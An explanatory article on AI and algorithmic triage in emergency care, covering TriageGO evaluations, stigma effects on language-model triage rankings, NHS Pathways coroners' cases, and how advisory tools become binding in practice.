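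The critical care outcome also depends partly on hospital decisions. Patients graded level 2 get closer attention, which may itself make an intensive care admission more likely and so make the grade look correct. Deaths are less affected by this problem, but the study used them to identify who had been critically ill and didn't test whether fewer patients died. It also didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department to see whether better grades led to better health.

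The people who evaluated TriageGO had a stake in it. Researchers from Yale and Johns Hopkins created the program and ran the study. According to *The Impact of AI Tools on Triage Efficiency and Patient Care*, a blog post from the software vendor Simbo AI, Johns Hopkins researchers first developed it with a company called Stocastic, and the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter later bought it. Scott Levin, lead author on the 2026 economic evaluation, now works at Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter. Taylor co-wrote that evaluation. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and the team did publish the disappointing result for surgery, but a replication by researchers with no connection to the tool would be more convincing.

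A hospital might want such a tool for financial reasons even if it caught no additional critically ill patients. In the economic evaluation, revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million, mainly because they handled 9.6% more visits. Their operating margin grew by $12.6 million if most costs stay fixed regardless of the number of visits, or by $0.9 million if every visit adds the same cost. Under either assumption, the money comes from moving patients through faster, and the calculation does not include the value of nurses catching the software's errors.

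### How much other evidence is there?

Studies of AI triage in working departments are rare. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) found six studies of clinical effects, from South Korea, Germany, Greece, Taiwan and China. They ranged in size from 146 to 22,272 patients. Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, describe the tools' effect on patients as poorly defined.

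Nine emergency departments in Shanghai have piloted another AI tool that suggests a triage level. Hospital rules leave the final decision to the nurse, who may question or override the suggestion. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 nurses who had used the tool for at least three months. Nurses had a better opinion of the tool if they felt able to use it, question it and report concerns about it without being blamed. The survey measured attitudes at one point in time. It did not record how often nurses overrode the tool or whether they were right to, so it provides little evidence about safety. But it suggests that nurses who have the same formal permission to disagree may not feel equally free to do so.

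A larger body of research tests the models on patient records. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI and remote triage published by the end of 2025. It pools four studies of models that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults. Their average ranking accuracy, the measure used earlier for Epic's sepsis models, was 0.874. In four studies that compared a model directly with conventional triage, the model's ranking accuracy was 0.065 to 0.12 higher.

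Ashour and colleagues then modelled what such accuracy could mean for 10,000 emergency visits. Under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more people. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends too, that is between three and four false escalations for each additional patient caught, far fewer than the 28 extra ambulance dispatches per recognized cardiac arrest calculated in Copenhagen. Many departments would accept this trade, but one with no free beds might not.

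These are projections. In practice, the TriageGO departments caught more critically ill patients with almost the same number of high-acuity grades, so they seem to have avoided the extra false escalations. If 4% of their patients needed critical care (an invented figure), the improvement would have meant about 17 fewer missed cases per 10,000 visits, which is within the modelled range.

Ashour and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet justify routine use. One reason is that ranking accuracy describes a model's performance across all possible thresholds, while a department has to choose one. A model can rank patients well and still miss many who become critically ill at the threshold in use, and most of the studies gave too little detail to check. Many also failed to report calibration, meaning whether 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% become critically ill. Calibration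 matters a great deal for a tool like TriageGO, which assigns a level by whether a probability passes a fixed threshold. If the model understates everyone's risk, it can rank patients correctly and still give too many of them level 3.

The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. Few studies tested a model outside the hospitals that supplied its data, and there was little research on children. Ashour and colleagues ask for prospective studies at several hospitals, with separate checks for different groups of patients.

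### When a detail in the record lowers a patient's priority

A 2026 test of language models shows why those separate checks are needed. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas published it in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. Using real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, they paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, one of whom later deteriorated while the other did not. They asked three open-source models which patient should be seen first. With only neutral clinical information, all three did much better than chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

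The researchers then added a detail to that patient's record and asked the models again. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This detail did some harm with every model and at both hospitals. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.5% of comparisons.

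Stigmatizing versions of a detail did more harm than neutral ones every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) gives two of the pairs. One compares "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", and the other compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today".

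These phrases differ in content as well as tone, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But the extra content in the second pair makes the result more worrying, because someone who injected heroin that day is at risk of overdose and serious infection, which are reasons to see the patient sooner.

The percentages do not show how often a hospital would put patients in the wrong order. The researchers added each detail to the patient who was going to deteriorate, so any detail that moved a patient down the queue would do harm in this test. The models also compared two patients at a time instead of ranking a full waiting room, and the effects varied a lot between models.

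Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm. That finding may not hold for other models or methods, because Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, reported bias by sex and race when language models triaged emergency patients. Jarrett advises testing each tool against real patients' outcomes before using it.

An advisory label relies on the nurse to notice when a model has unfairly ranked a patient too low. But UT Southwestern points out that human triage shows a similar pattern with patients whom staff call "frequent flyers". If the nurse and the model share a bias, they will tend to miss the same patients. Their assessments may not be independent either, since a colleague's description of the patient can influence both. If the 28-year-old's record said that she had come in 17 times that year, the model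 might rank her lower, and a nurse who had read the same line might see nothing wrong with the ranking.

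## What happens when the person using the tool is not trained to question it?

A triage nurse can see the patient and has the clinical training to question a tool's suggestion. Most users of NHS Pathways, England's main telephone triage software, have neither advantage. They are health advisers, call handlers without a clinical qualification who answer the 111 urgent care helpline and many 999 emergency calls. The NHS expects them to enter accurate answers and to bring in a clinician when they can't handle a call, but it doesn't expect them to notice when the software reaches the wrong result.

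### How a call becomes a disposition

The NHS introduced Pathways in 2005. According to NHS England's 2026 letter to a London coroner, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (the title of all its replies to coroners), the system supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month by telephone, online and in person. Every 111 service uses Pathways, as do more than half of England's 999 services. The rest use the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a commercial product.

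Pathways is a fixed question tree, not machine learning. Doctors, nurses and paramedics write the questions and the links between them, and the same answers always lead to the same result. That result is the disposition, which NHS Digital, in *Inquest into the death of Esma Guzel* (2022), defined as the skills a patient needs and how soon. (NHS Digital ran Pathways until NHS England absorbed it in 2023.) A telephone assessment goes through four steps:

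1. The adviser checks for immediate threats to life, such as unconsciousness, severe breathlessness or heavy bleeding. Some answers send an ambulance at once.
2. The adviser establishes the main symptom and chooses the matching pathway, such as "vomiting" or "headache". Notes on the screen explain when to use each one.
3. The adviser works through that pathway's questions, which rule out the most serious causes first.
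4. When an answer points to a particular level of care, the assessment ends with a disposition, such as "ambulance" or "speak to a clinician within 2 hours".

Each ambulance disposition has a category that determines how quickly an ambulance should arrive. Under national standards introduced in 2017, ambulances should reach category 1 patients, whose lives are in immediate danger, in an average of 7 minutes, and category 2 patients in an average of 18. They should reach nine in ten category 3 patients within two hours.

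Many of the questions replace a clinical judgment with something a caller can see. The adviser asks whether bleeding has been heavy in the last two hours, rather than whether it is dangerous, with a note that heavy bleeding might soak through a towel (NHS England's reply on the death of Kenneth Cully, 2026). If an adult has lost two or more mugfuls of blood and blood is spurting from a wound, the result is a category 2 ambulance.

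The tree also contains no diagnoses. An adviser who suspects meningitis will not find it among the options, although more than 100 pathways check for a rash that does not fade under pressure in someone too ill for normal activities. If the 28-year-old with abdominal pain had rung 111 instead of going to an emergency department, the adviser could have asked whether her skin was cold and clammy, but could not have measured the heart rate of 120 that moved her to level 2 at the triage desk.

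### Who is making the decision?

The NHS calls Pathways a clinical decision support system, but it gives call handlers their questions and advice on screen and leaves them little to decide. In 2020 a coroner criticized the call handlers' training pack for not explaining that one dose of adrenaline is rarely enough for a severe allergic reaction. NHS Digital replied in *Inquest into the death of Shanté Andreé Marie Turay-Thomas* (2020) that it would be unsafe to require non-clinical staff to "exercise knowledge or judgment, or act unprompted by the system" in this way.

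That reply concerned first aid instructions, but NHS Digital took a similar view of triage two years later, after the death of a child named Esma Guzel. The coroner was concerned that the software took no account of an earlier visit to a family doctor. NHS Digital answered that advisers would need discretion to decide which earlier visits mattered, and that it would not be safe for non-clinical staff to exercise that discretion.

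This policy is sensible, because an adviser who overruled the software on a hunch after a short training course would probably introduce more errors than they caught. But it is hard to reconcile with a label that implies a person weighs the advice. The approved way to depart from the software is to pass the call to a clinician, and many calls never involve one. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* that about half of 111 calls go on to an urgent care provider, where a clinician usually calls the patient back.

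Advisers do use judgment, but mostly about what to enter. They decide which symptom is the main one, whether a caller's description amounts to a "yes" and when a call is beyond their ability to handle. Pathways training material quoted in NHS Digital's *Regulation 28 (Report to Prevent Future Deaths)* (2019) says that deciding how hard to press to speak to the patient takes "skilled judgement on the part of the person handling it".

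An adviser's choice of pathway can determine whether a clinician hears about the patient. In June 2025 a care home worker told 111 that Christine Clegg, aged 79, had "put herself on the floor" and had a bump on her head. She had actually fallen, and the wound was bleeding. The adviser chose the pathway for scratches, grazes and minor wounds, which ended in first aid advice. Clegg died of bleeding around the brain. In *Christine Clegg*, the coroner, Robinson (2026), noted that the head injury pathway leads to a clinician even when every answer is reassuring. She suggested barring injuries above the neck from the minor wounds pathway, so that the outcome would no longer depend on the adviser's choice.

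The joint miss rate has to change to fit such a service. The share of the tool's misses that its user catches, c, becomes

c = e·k

where e is the share of those misses that advisers pass to a clinician in time, and k is the share of these that the clinician corrects. Suppose advisers pass on half and the clinician corrects 80%. Then c is only 0.4. In the invented department where the tool missed 30 critically ill patients, 18 would remain missed, compared with 6 when a nurse judged every patient independently.

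### Anaphylaxis in category 2

When an inquest in England or Wales reveals a continuing risk to life, the coroner must send a prevention of future deaths report to whoever could reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to reply. These reports and replies describe calls in far more detail than any accuracy study.

Shanté Turay-Thomas, an 18-year-old with a nut allergy, died in September 2018 of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after eating hazelnuts. Her mother had rung 111, where Pathways put anaphylaxis in category 2. The coroner called this the wrong category and found that a 999 call would have been put in category 1 (Hassell, 2020, *Regulation 28*). An adviser who followed every instruction would still have requested the slower response. National advisory groups had approved the category in 2017, and NHS Digital raised anaphylaxis to category 1 in October 2019.

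The call handler also made mistakes. He did not ask to speak to Shanté, and he left a box ticked, so the system recorded her grandmother's address. Escalating the call to a clinician helped only partly. The clinician corrected the address, but because of a technical fault, the call management software did not update colleagues' screens.

No one at 999 checked the category that 111 had set. Hassell found that 999 staff do not change a 111 category unless one of their own clinicians has spoken to the patient. NHS Digital defended this practice, saying that repeating triage for category 1 and 2 calls would take too long and that 999 was "not designed or intended" to be a safety net for 111. The concern about delay is reasonable, but under this practice, 999 can correct a wrong category 2 placement only if one of its clinicians speaks to the patient.

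1COR's *Clodagh Bradley QC acts for family of Shante Turay-Thomas in anaphylaxis inquest* (2020), from the family's barristers, lists what the coroner concluded would have prevented her death. The list includes a different category for the call and no errors by the call handler, but also earlier steps such as training from her family doctors to carry two adrenaline pens and a prescription for the correct dose.

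The failure to speak to Shanté led NHS Digital to add an on-screen question in January 2020, "Is it possible for me to speak to them?", which advisers must ask when someone rings on a patient's behalf. In February 2019, it had told another coroner who raised the same problem that its training already covered it. An on-screen prompt is a more dependable safeguard than an instruction that an adviser has to remember, but it makes the adviser's role even more mechanical.

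### A patient who could not answer

Hannah Royle was 16, autistic and non-verbal, with a severe learning disability. In June 2020 she had diarrhea and began vomiting, and her father rang 111. The triage result was a call from a primary care doctor within 12 hours. Her mother rang about three hours later and said that Hannah couldn't keep fluids down, that her abdomen was "tight as a drum" and that she might have a blockage. The call handler recorded three "not sure" answers, which should prompt a handler to seek clinical help, and he consulted a clinical adviser, who told him to ask more questions. He then asked Hannah's mother to drive her to hospital, and Hannah's heart stopped on the way. Her stomach had twisted, and she died on July 1.

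In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths*, the coroner, Henderson (2021), concluded that neglect had contributed to the death. She found that the handlers on both calls had completed the algorithm incorrectly and failed to recognize a complex case. She also faulted the algorithm for making no allowance for disability, and found its abdominal pain questions too weak.

NHS Digital (2021) disputed the criticism of the software. It argued that routine questions about medical history could delay the assessment of life-threatening symptoms, that non-clinical staff could not safely interpret the answers, and that a blanket rule for learning disabilities would be inappropriate. Two medical royal colleges reviewed the abdominal pain questions and recommended no change. NHS Digital said both calls should have gone to a clinician as "complex calls", which already include any call in which the caller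 mentions past medical history. Hannah's protection was therefore a rule from the adviser's training, and no question on the screen ensured that anyone applied it.

The handler asked for help, but escalation failed too. Henderson described the clinical adviser's skills as "wholly inadequate for her position", because the adviser had no recent or relevant experience as an emergency department nurse. The Pathways license requires qualified clinicians but leaves the local service to judge their competence. Henderson did not criticize the hospitals. One restarted Hannah's heart and another operated, but by then her brain had gone too long without oxygen.

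Hannah's parents said they would have rung 999 if they had known that 111 call handlers need no healthcare qualification. Henderson thought the title "health advisor" misled the public, and in 2026 she raised a similar objection to "emergency medical advisor", a title used by one 999 service. Such titles can lead callers to believe that someone qualified is judging the tool's result, and an advisory label can mislead a hospital in the same way.

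### Blue lips in two systems

Theo Tuikubulau was three when he died of sepsis in July 2022. In the preceding days his mother made several calls to 111 and 999. She said his lips had turned "a little blue" and he was fighting for every breath. In Devon, where they lived, 999 used MPDS and 111 used Pathways. The coroner reported that this information led to category 1 in MPDS and category 2 in Pathways (Wiltshire, 2026, *Theo Tuikubulau*).

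In September 2025 NHS England confirmed that a caller's mention of blue lips counts as ineffective breathing in MPDS but was not a specific trigger for category 1 in Pathways. In March 2026, NHS England's further reply on Theo (2026) nevertheless concluded that neither system needed to change. It argued that sending a category 1 response to every patient with any blueness could delay help for the sickest. It also stated that both systems would give category 1 to a child like Theo, who was fighting for breath and drifting in and out of consciousness.

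Wiltshire asked how that could be right, since the inquest had heard that both systems triaged Theo correctly and reached different results. NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) answered by setting out the Pathways questions for a child aged one to four:

- If the adviser records the child as not conscious, the next question is whether the child is breathing in and out normally. "No" or "not sure" leads to category 1. "Yes" leads to questions about slow and noisy breathing, where a worrying or uncertain answer also leads to category 1.
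- If the adviser records the child as conscious, an early question is whether the child is fighting desperately for every breath. If so, a few further questions, such as whether the child might be choking, decide between category 1 and category 2.

NHS England wrote that children under five who drift in and out of consciousness should count as unconscious, and test calls entered that way reached category 1 in both systems. This moves the fault from the software to the adviser's entry, but it does not fully answer the coroner. If Theo's consciousness was fluctuating during the 111 call, recording him as conscious was a mistake, and the inquest should not have been told that the triage was correct. If he was conscious throughout, the two systems can still give different categories to a child with blue lips who is fighting for breath, because either symptom leads to category 1 in MPDS even if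 the patient is conscious.

NHS England promised to advise services that a call handler who cannot tell whether a young child is conscious needs immediate support. That support may come from a supervisor instead of a clinician. The handover between services is harder to fix, because a child's ambulance category can still depend on which number a parent dials. The jury found that missed opportunities for earlier care contributed to Theo's death, but did not say in its published conclusion whether the ambulance category was one of them.

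### A mistake that raised the priority

In January 2025, surgeons removed a large pituitary tumor from Muluembet Yohanes, who was 53. The hospital told her to seek medical help immediately if she vomited more than once. A week after the operation, her son rang 111 and reported the brain surgery and 48 hours of vomiting. The call handler entered the surgery as a "head injury". According to the coroner, Lee (2026), in *Muluembet Yohanes*, this error gave her a higher priority than she would otherwise have received, and the outcome of the call was that she should speak to a clinician within two hours.

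A clinician rang after 57 minutes, heard about the operation and the vomiting, and advised her to stay at home and drink plenty. Nobody asked what the hospital had told her. Her son called again the next morning, but he was not with her, so the adviser did no assessment and said she could go to hospital. Less than two hours later she was unresponsive, and paramedics found her in cardiac arrest. The hospital found dangerously low blood sodium, a known complication of the surgery. Lee could not say whether earlier recognition would have saved her.

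In this case, the software and the adviser both made the call less accurate, but escalation was quick. The most important opportunity came afterwards, when a qualified clinician at the next service had the relevant history and did not act on it. Lee noted that the clinician had no prompt about brain surgery or discharge advice either. NHS England replied that it could not comment on how individual services work, but that medical history should be a key factor in any clinical assessment.

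NHS England declined to add neurosurgery to the notes for advisers, because Pathways works from symptoms and cannot list every procedure. It pointed to a separate route for patients with "predetermined management plans", which covers recent hospital discharge, and promised to review the training for it. Some pathways also include a question about operations in the last seven days, but an assessment may end before reaching it. Yohanes first sought help exactly seven days after her operation, so the question would only just have applied to her.

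### When a clinician overruled the software

Susan Longden died in February 2018 after her husband rang 111 about her severe abdominal pain, which had begun soon after a medical procedure. The coroner criticized Pathways for not asking about recent procedures. NHS Digital admitted that the questions for severe pain did not cover this, but said the software had still recommended a category 3 ambulance. Under a local process, the call went to a clinician to confirm that she needed the ambulance, and the clinician downgraded the response to contact with primary care within two hours.

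NHS Digital had an interest in this account, which cleared its product. It also reported that the 111 provider's investigation had found missed opportunities in the downgrade. If the account is right, an untrained adviser who followed the tool would have given a safer answer than the clinician who questioned it.

The ambulance might not have saved her. According to the Weston Mercury, staff told her husband that a doctor would take two hours and an ambulance two and a half. The coroner thought that call handlers had not recognized how serious her condition was. Even category 3 was a fairly low priority for someone so ill.

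### "If in doubt, shout"

NHS England's case for Pathways relies on clinicians rather than on the adviser's judgment of the result. Clinicians must be available at all hours and immediately accessible during live calls, which NHS England calls "a core system control". Advisers learn the motto "If in doubt, shout" and must seek help with complex calls. They also train on each new release, about every 12 weeks, and auditors review their calls every month.

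This is a better safeguard than a label because it gives someone with relevant knowledge a defined role in the call. But it depends on the adviser having doubts. The adviser who chose the minor wounds pathway for Christine Clegg had heard a plausible account from a care worker and had little reason for doubt.

Even a call handler who has doubts may not reach a clinician in time. In July 2024 the parents of Oliver Shelley, aged 17, rang 999 to report vomiting, reduced consciousness and a rash that did not fade, and said they feared meningitis. The call handler could not decide which symptom was the main one, asked a senior colleague without clinical training whether there was a meningitis pathway, and then placed the call in a queue for a clinician. In *Oliver Shelley*, the coroner (Henderson, 2026) found that a call promised within 20 minutes came after 1 hour and 41 minutes. By then his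 parents had driven him to hospital, where he died that night.

In its reply on Oliver (2026), NHS England concluded that the pathways for rash, vomiting, headache and behavior change would all have led to a category 2 ambulance, so choosing one at random would have produced a faster response than expressing doubt did. NHS England acknowledged that its expectations assume no operational delays, which local services have to manage. The ambulance service has since told staff to involve clinicians earlier when a patient has several symptoms or unclear ones, and has begun ranking its clinical queue by risk.

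Audits have a different weakness. The first audit of Shanté's call caught the wrong address but missed how badly the rest of the call had gone. Even a perfect audit of whether the handler followed the software would not have found fault with the software's category for anaphylaxis. To find that kind of error, a service has to compare dispositions with patients' outcomes.

Checks between services now cover more patients than they did in 2018. NHS England (2026) requires clinicians in ambulance control rooms to review category 3 and 4 calls, partly to manage scarce ambulances. It also reports that 999 control rooms have many more clinicians, who can reassess and upgrade patients such as young children with severe breathing difficulty. That could help a child in Theo's position. But Susan Longden's case shows that a second check can also overturn a correct first decision to send an ambulance.

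### Why inquests cannot give an error rate

By 2019, coroners had issued reports about Pathways after 11 deaths since 2015, according to a *Health Service Journal* count described in *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls* (Lovell, 2019). NHS England responded that 111 handled over 16 million calls a year and that such incidents were "extremely rare". Over four years, 11 reports would be about one for every 6 million calls.

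That figure gives almost no indication of how often the software is wrong. A report exists only if a patient dies, an inquest takes place, and the coroner connects the death with the call and sees a continuing risk. This excludes patients who survive a bad decision and those whose deaths looked natural and led to no inquest. Shanté's mother told the Natasha Allergy Research Foundation, in *Bereaved Families Call for Action to Prevent Future Anaphylaxis Deaths*, that she felt "lucky" that an inquest had taken place.

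A coroner's report also does not prove that the software caused the death. Everyone at an inquest already knows the diagnosis, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were on the phone. Kenneth Cully's coroner raised concerns about how Pathways assesses uncontrolled bleeding, but Cully's call had gone through the other system. NHS England replied that both systems would have assigned the call to category 2. Because of high demand, no ambulance was available for 1 hour and 20 minutes.

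Inquests are much better than tables of outcomes at showing how errors happen. A table would never have revealed the box left ticked or the screens that failed to update. At an inquest, witnesses give evidence on oath and coroners reconstruct calls minute by minute. Coroners can also require organizations to explain themselves in writing, although they cannot order changes. These replies need careful reading because each organization tends to place the fault in a part of the system that another one runs.

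### How often does telephone triage miss serious illness?

Sexton and colleagues studied 98,946 calls in northwest England from April 2019 to October 2020. In each, a health adviser using Pathways had judged that the patient needed urgent care, and a clinician, typically a nurse, had then called the patient back and triaged them again. The researchers checked which patients went to an emergency department or were admitted to hospital within 24 hours.

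| | Advisers with Pathways | Clinicians who called back |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within 2 hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Share of those patients later admitted | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Admitted patients who had been rated as needing care within 6 hours | 94.1% | 81.5% |
| Patients with the two highest emergency department grades who had been rated as needing care within 1 hour | 52.5% | 23.2% |

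The clinicians were far better at recognizing patients who could wait. They took about 50,000 calls out of the two-hour group, sparing urgent care services much unnecessary work. But they also gave a lower priority to many patients who were soon admitted to hospital. If a miss is any admitted patient not rated as needing care within six hours, the miss rate rose from 5.9% after the adviser's assessment to 18.5% after the clinician's.

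Many of those patients did not suffer from a mistake. Some became worse after the call, and others may have gone to hospital because the clinician told them what to watch for. Most of those the clinicians had rated less urgent went home within a day. The clinicians also used different software, so the study compares two combinations of person and tool. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that adding a trained person always makes triage safer. Individual clinicians also differed widely, with the odds of rating a later-admitted patient as non-urgent varying about 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians.

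Nobody knows how much of the first assessment's caution comes from the advisers. Some comes from the tree, because "not sure" often counts as a worrying answer. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, a study of calls about children, found that clinicians were more accurate, but it could not separate the advisers' effect from the algorithm's. For cardiac arrest, at least, call handlers using the tree seem to perform about as well as more highly trained staff. A review, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, gives a sensitivity of 75.9% for Pathways and 77.5% for Copenhagen's nurses and paramedics, although the studies counted arrests differently.

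Sexton and colleagues' sample left out patients whom Pathways had told to look after themselves, so it cannot show how many of them were seriously ill. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) included such patients, following 40,261 adults who rang 111 in Yorkshire between March and June 2020. Of the 1,200 who died or needed organ support within 30 days, triage had classed 74.2% as urgent. Of the 24,335 callers whom triage advised to care for themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, 310 (1.3%) died or needed organ support.

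Some of those 310 were probably not seriously ill when they rang, since 44% of all the deaths and organ failures in the study came more than a week after the first call. The disease was also new and the service was overloaded, so the figures may not apply to ordinary calls. But they show why 11 coroners' reports in four years cannot measure how often callers given a non-urgent disposition come to serious harm.

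Callers sometimes correct the system themselves, as Oliver Shelley's parents tried to do. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 3.6 million calls and found that 11% of people told to look after themselves or use primary care went to an emergency department anyway. Others ring again. Among patients in the COVID-19 study who died or needed organ support, the odds of having first received non-urgent advice were about 1.8 times as high for those who contacted 111 twice as for those who contacted it once, and about four times as high for those who contacted it at least three times.

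A repeat call is therefore a warning that even an adviser with no clinical training can recognize. The 111 rules already require a patient who rings three times in four days to speak to a clinician, unless an ambulance is needed. The COVID-19 results suggest that involving a clinician at the second call might catch more errors, if enough clinicians were available.

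## How does advice become a rule at work?

NHS England does not want health advisers to second-guess Pathways, whereas hospitals usually tell nurses and doctors that the decision is theirs. But an organization can make advice nearly binding for qualified staff without changing the advisory label. It can let the advice take effect unless someone objects, attach a protocol to a score, require a reason for every override, set targets for agreement, or leave staff too little time to disagree.

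### What it costs to disagree

Suppose the software has entered "3" for the 28-year-old with abdominal pain, and the nurse suspects the patient belongs at level 2. If the box had started empty and the nurse had run out of time, the patient would have no grade and somebody would probably notice. Because the box is already filled in, the patient stays at level 3 unless the nurse finds time to change it.

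A simple model shows how the other pressures work. Say the nurse thinks there is a probability p that the tool is wrong. Disagreeing takes effort o, such as writing a reason or calling a doctor. If the nurse overrides the tool and turns out to be mistaken, the nurse loses B. If the nurse accepts advice that turns out to be wrong, the nurse loses A. Overriding is worthwhile for the nurse when p·A is greater than o + (1 − p)·B, which rearranges to

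p > (o + B) / (A + B)

| Workplace (invented numbers) | A | B | o | How sure the nurse must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame for both mistakes, no extra work | 1 | 1 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Three times the blame for a mistaken override | 1 | 3 | 0 | More than 75% |
| The same, plus a written reason and a phone call | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | More than 87.5% |
| The same, but following the tool halves the blame for accepting an error | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | Never worthwhile |

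The threshold that best serves the patient is very different. If being left in the waiting room with internal bleeding is 20 times as bad as occupying a bed unnecessarily, the nurse should move her to level 2 whenever the chance that "3" is wrong exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Real nurses don't calculate like this, and they care about their patients. But a hospital that discourages disagreement with the tool works against that concern, and so does the fear that a jury will punish a mistaken override.

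Targets for how often staff agree with a tool can do harm even when staff have perfect judgment. If a tool is right for 90% of patients and managers expect nurses to agree with it for 95%, the nurses must accept at least half of its errors to meet the target. In general, the share of errors they must accept is at least (t − a) / (1 − a), where t is the target and a is the tool's accuracy.

When a protocol is tied to a threshold, the nurse has to decide whether to break a rule rather than whether the patient is likely to have sepsis.

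### Two thresholds in a care program

An older American example combined an automatic rule with a request for a doctor's judgment. Many health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

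The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment in the program if the software's risk score put them above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information about each patient and considered whether the program would help.

The software did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's care costs for the following year as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how the health system treated them. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients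 had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

The researchers simulated the effect on enrollment by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair was equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors could in principle have corrected some of this bias, since they knew their patients and the score did not bind them. The researchers compared the patients who enrolled with the patients four simulated rules would have selected.

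| Who gets a place | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Patients with the most predicted illnesses among those with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Patients with the highest predicted costs overall | 17.2% |
| Patients with the most predicted illnesses overall | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may be generous. The gap between actual enrollment and random choice is 0.9 percentage points, or about 12 of roughly 1,300 enrollments, and the published P value is 0.83, so the data are compatible with no correction at all. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the Black share by 8.6 points. (The 46.5% is not a fair benchmark for the doctors, because it describes the larger group above the 97th percentile.)

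Enrollment departed a long way from the score, so the doctors were not simply following it, but the departures did not correct the score's error. The top threshold alone automatically identified about 3% of patients, while the program enrolled only 1.3%, so more than half of those identified never joined. The enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, whereas those with the highest predicted costs would have accounted for 10%. The enrolled patients had about as many chronic illnesses as patients chosen at random with the same scores would have had.

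Some of this was outside the doctors' control, because enrollment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended. Doctors may also have looked for the patients who would benefit most, and those are not always the sickest. And nobody had told them that the score understated Black patients' needs, which is hard to notice when seeing one patient at a time.

Changing what the software predicted was a better correction. The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2019 they hoped to include improvements like this in a future release.

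Obermeyer told Hilke Schellmann, for Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), that algorithms of this kind still screen 100 to 150 million people a year, and asked why no system exists to catch biased ones before hospitals use them. A 2024 federal rule requires health organizations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by their decision support tools, but it does not require anyone to approve a tool before it is used.

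### Sepsis alerts that nurses felt they had to follow

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, she said hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol after such an alert. She would have needed a physician's approval to override it, and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, despite the added cost and risk of infection, and the test was negative.

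UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the newspaper that such protocols were "recommended but not required" and that it disciplined nurses for overriding an algorithm only if they had blatantly violated standards of care. It said a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

It is unclear from the report which account is right, and both could be partly true, since staff on a ward can treat a recommendation as an order. Even by the hospital's account, disagreeing took more work than complying, because it meant contacting a physician. Following the alert may still have been reasonable despite the negative test, because people with leukemia are especially vulnerable to infection and a blood test is one way to check a worrying alert.

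Scientific American describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada in which a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

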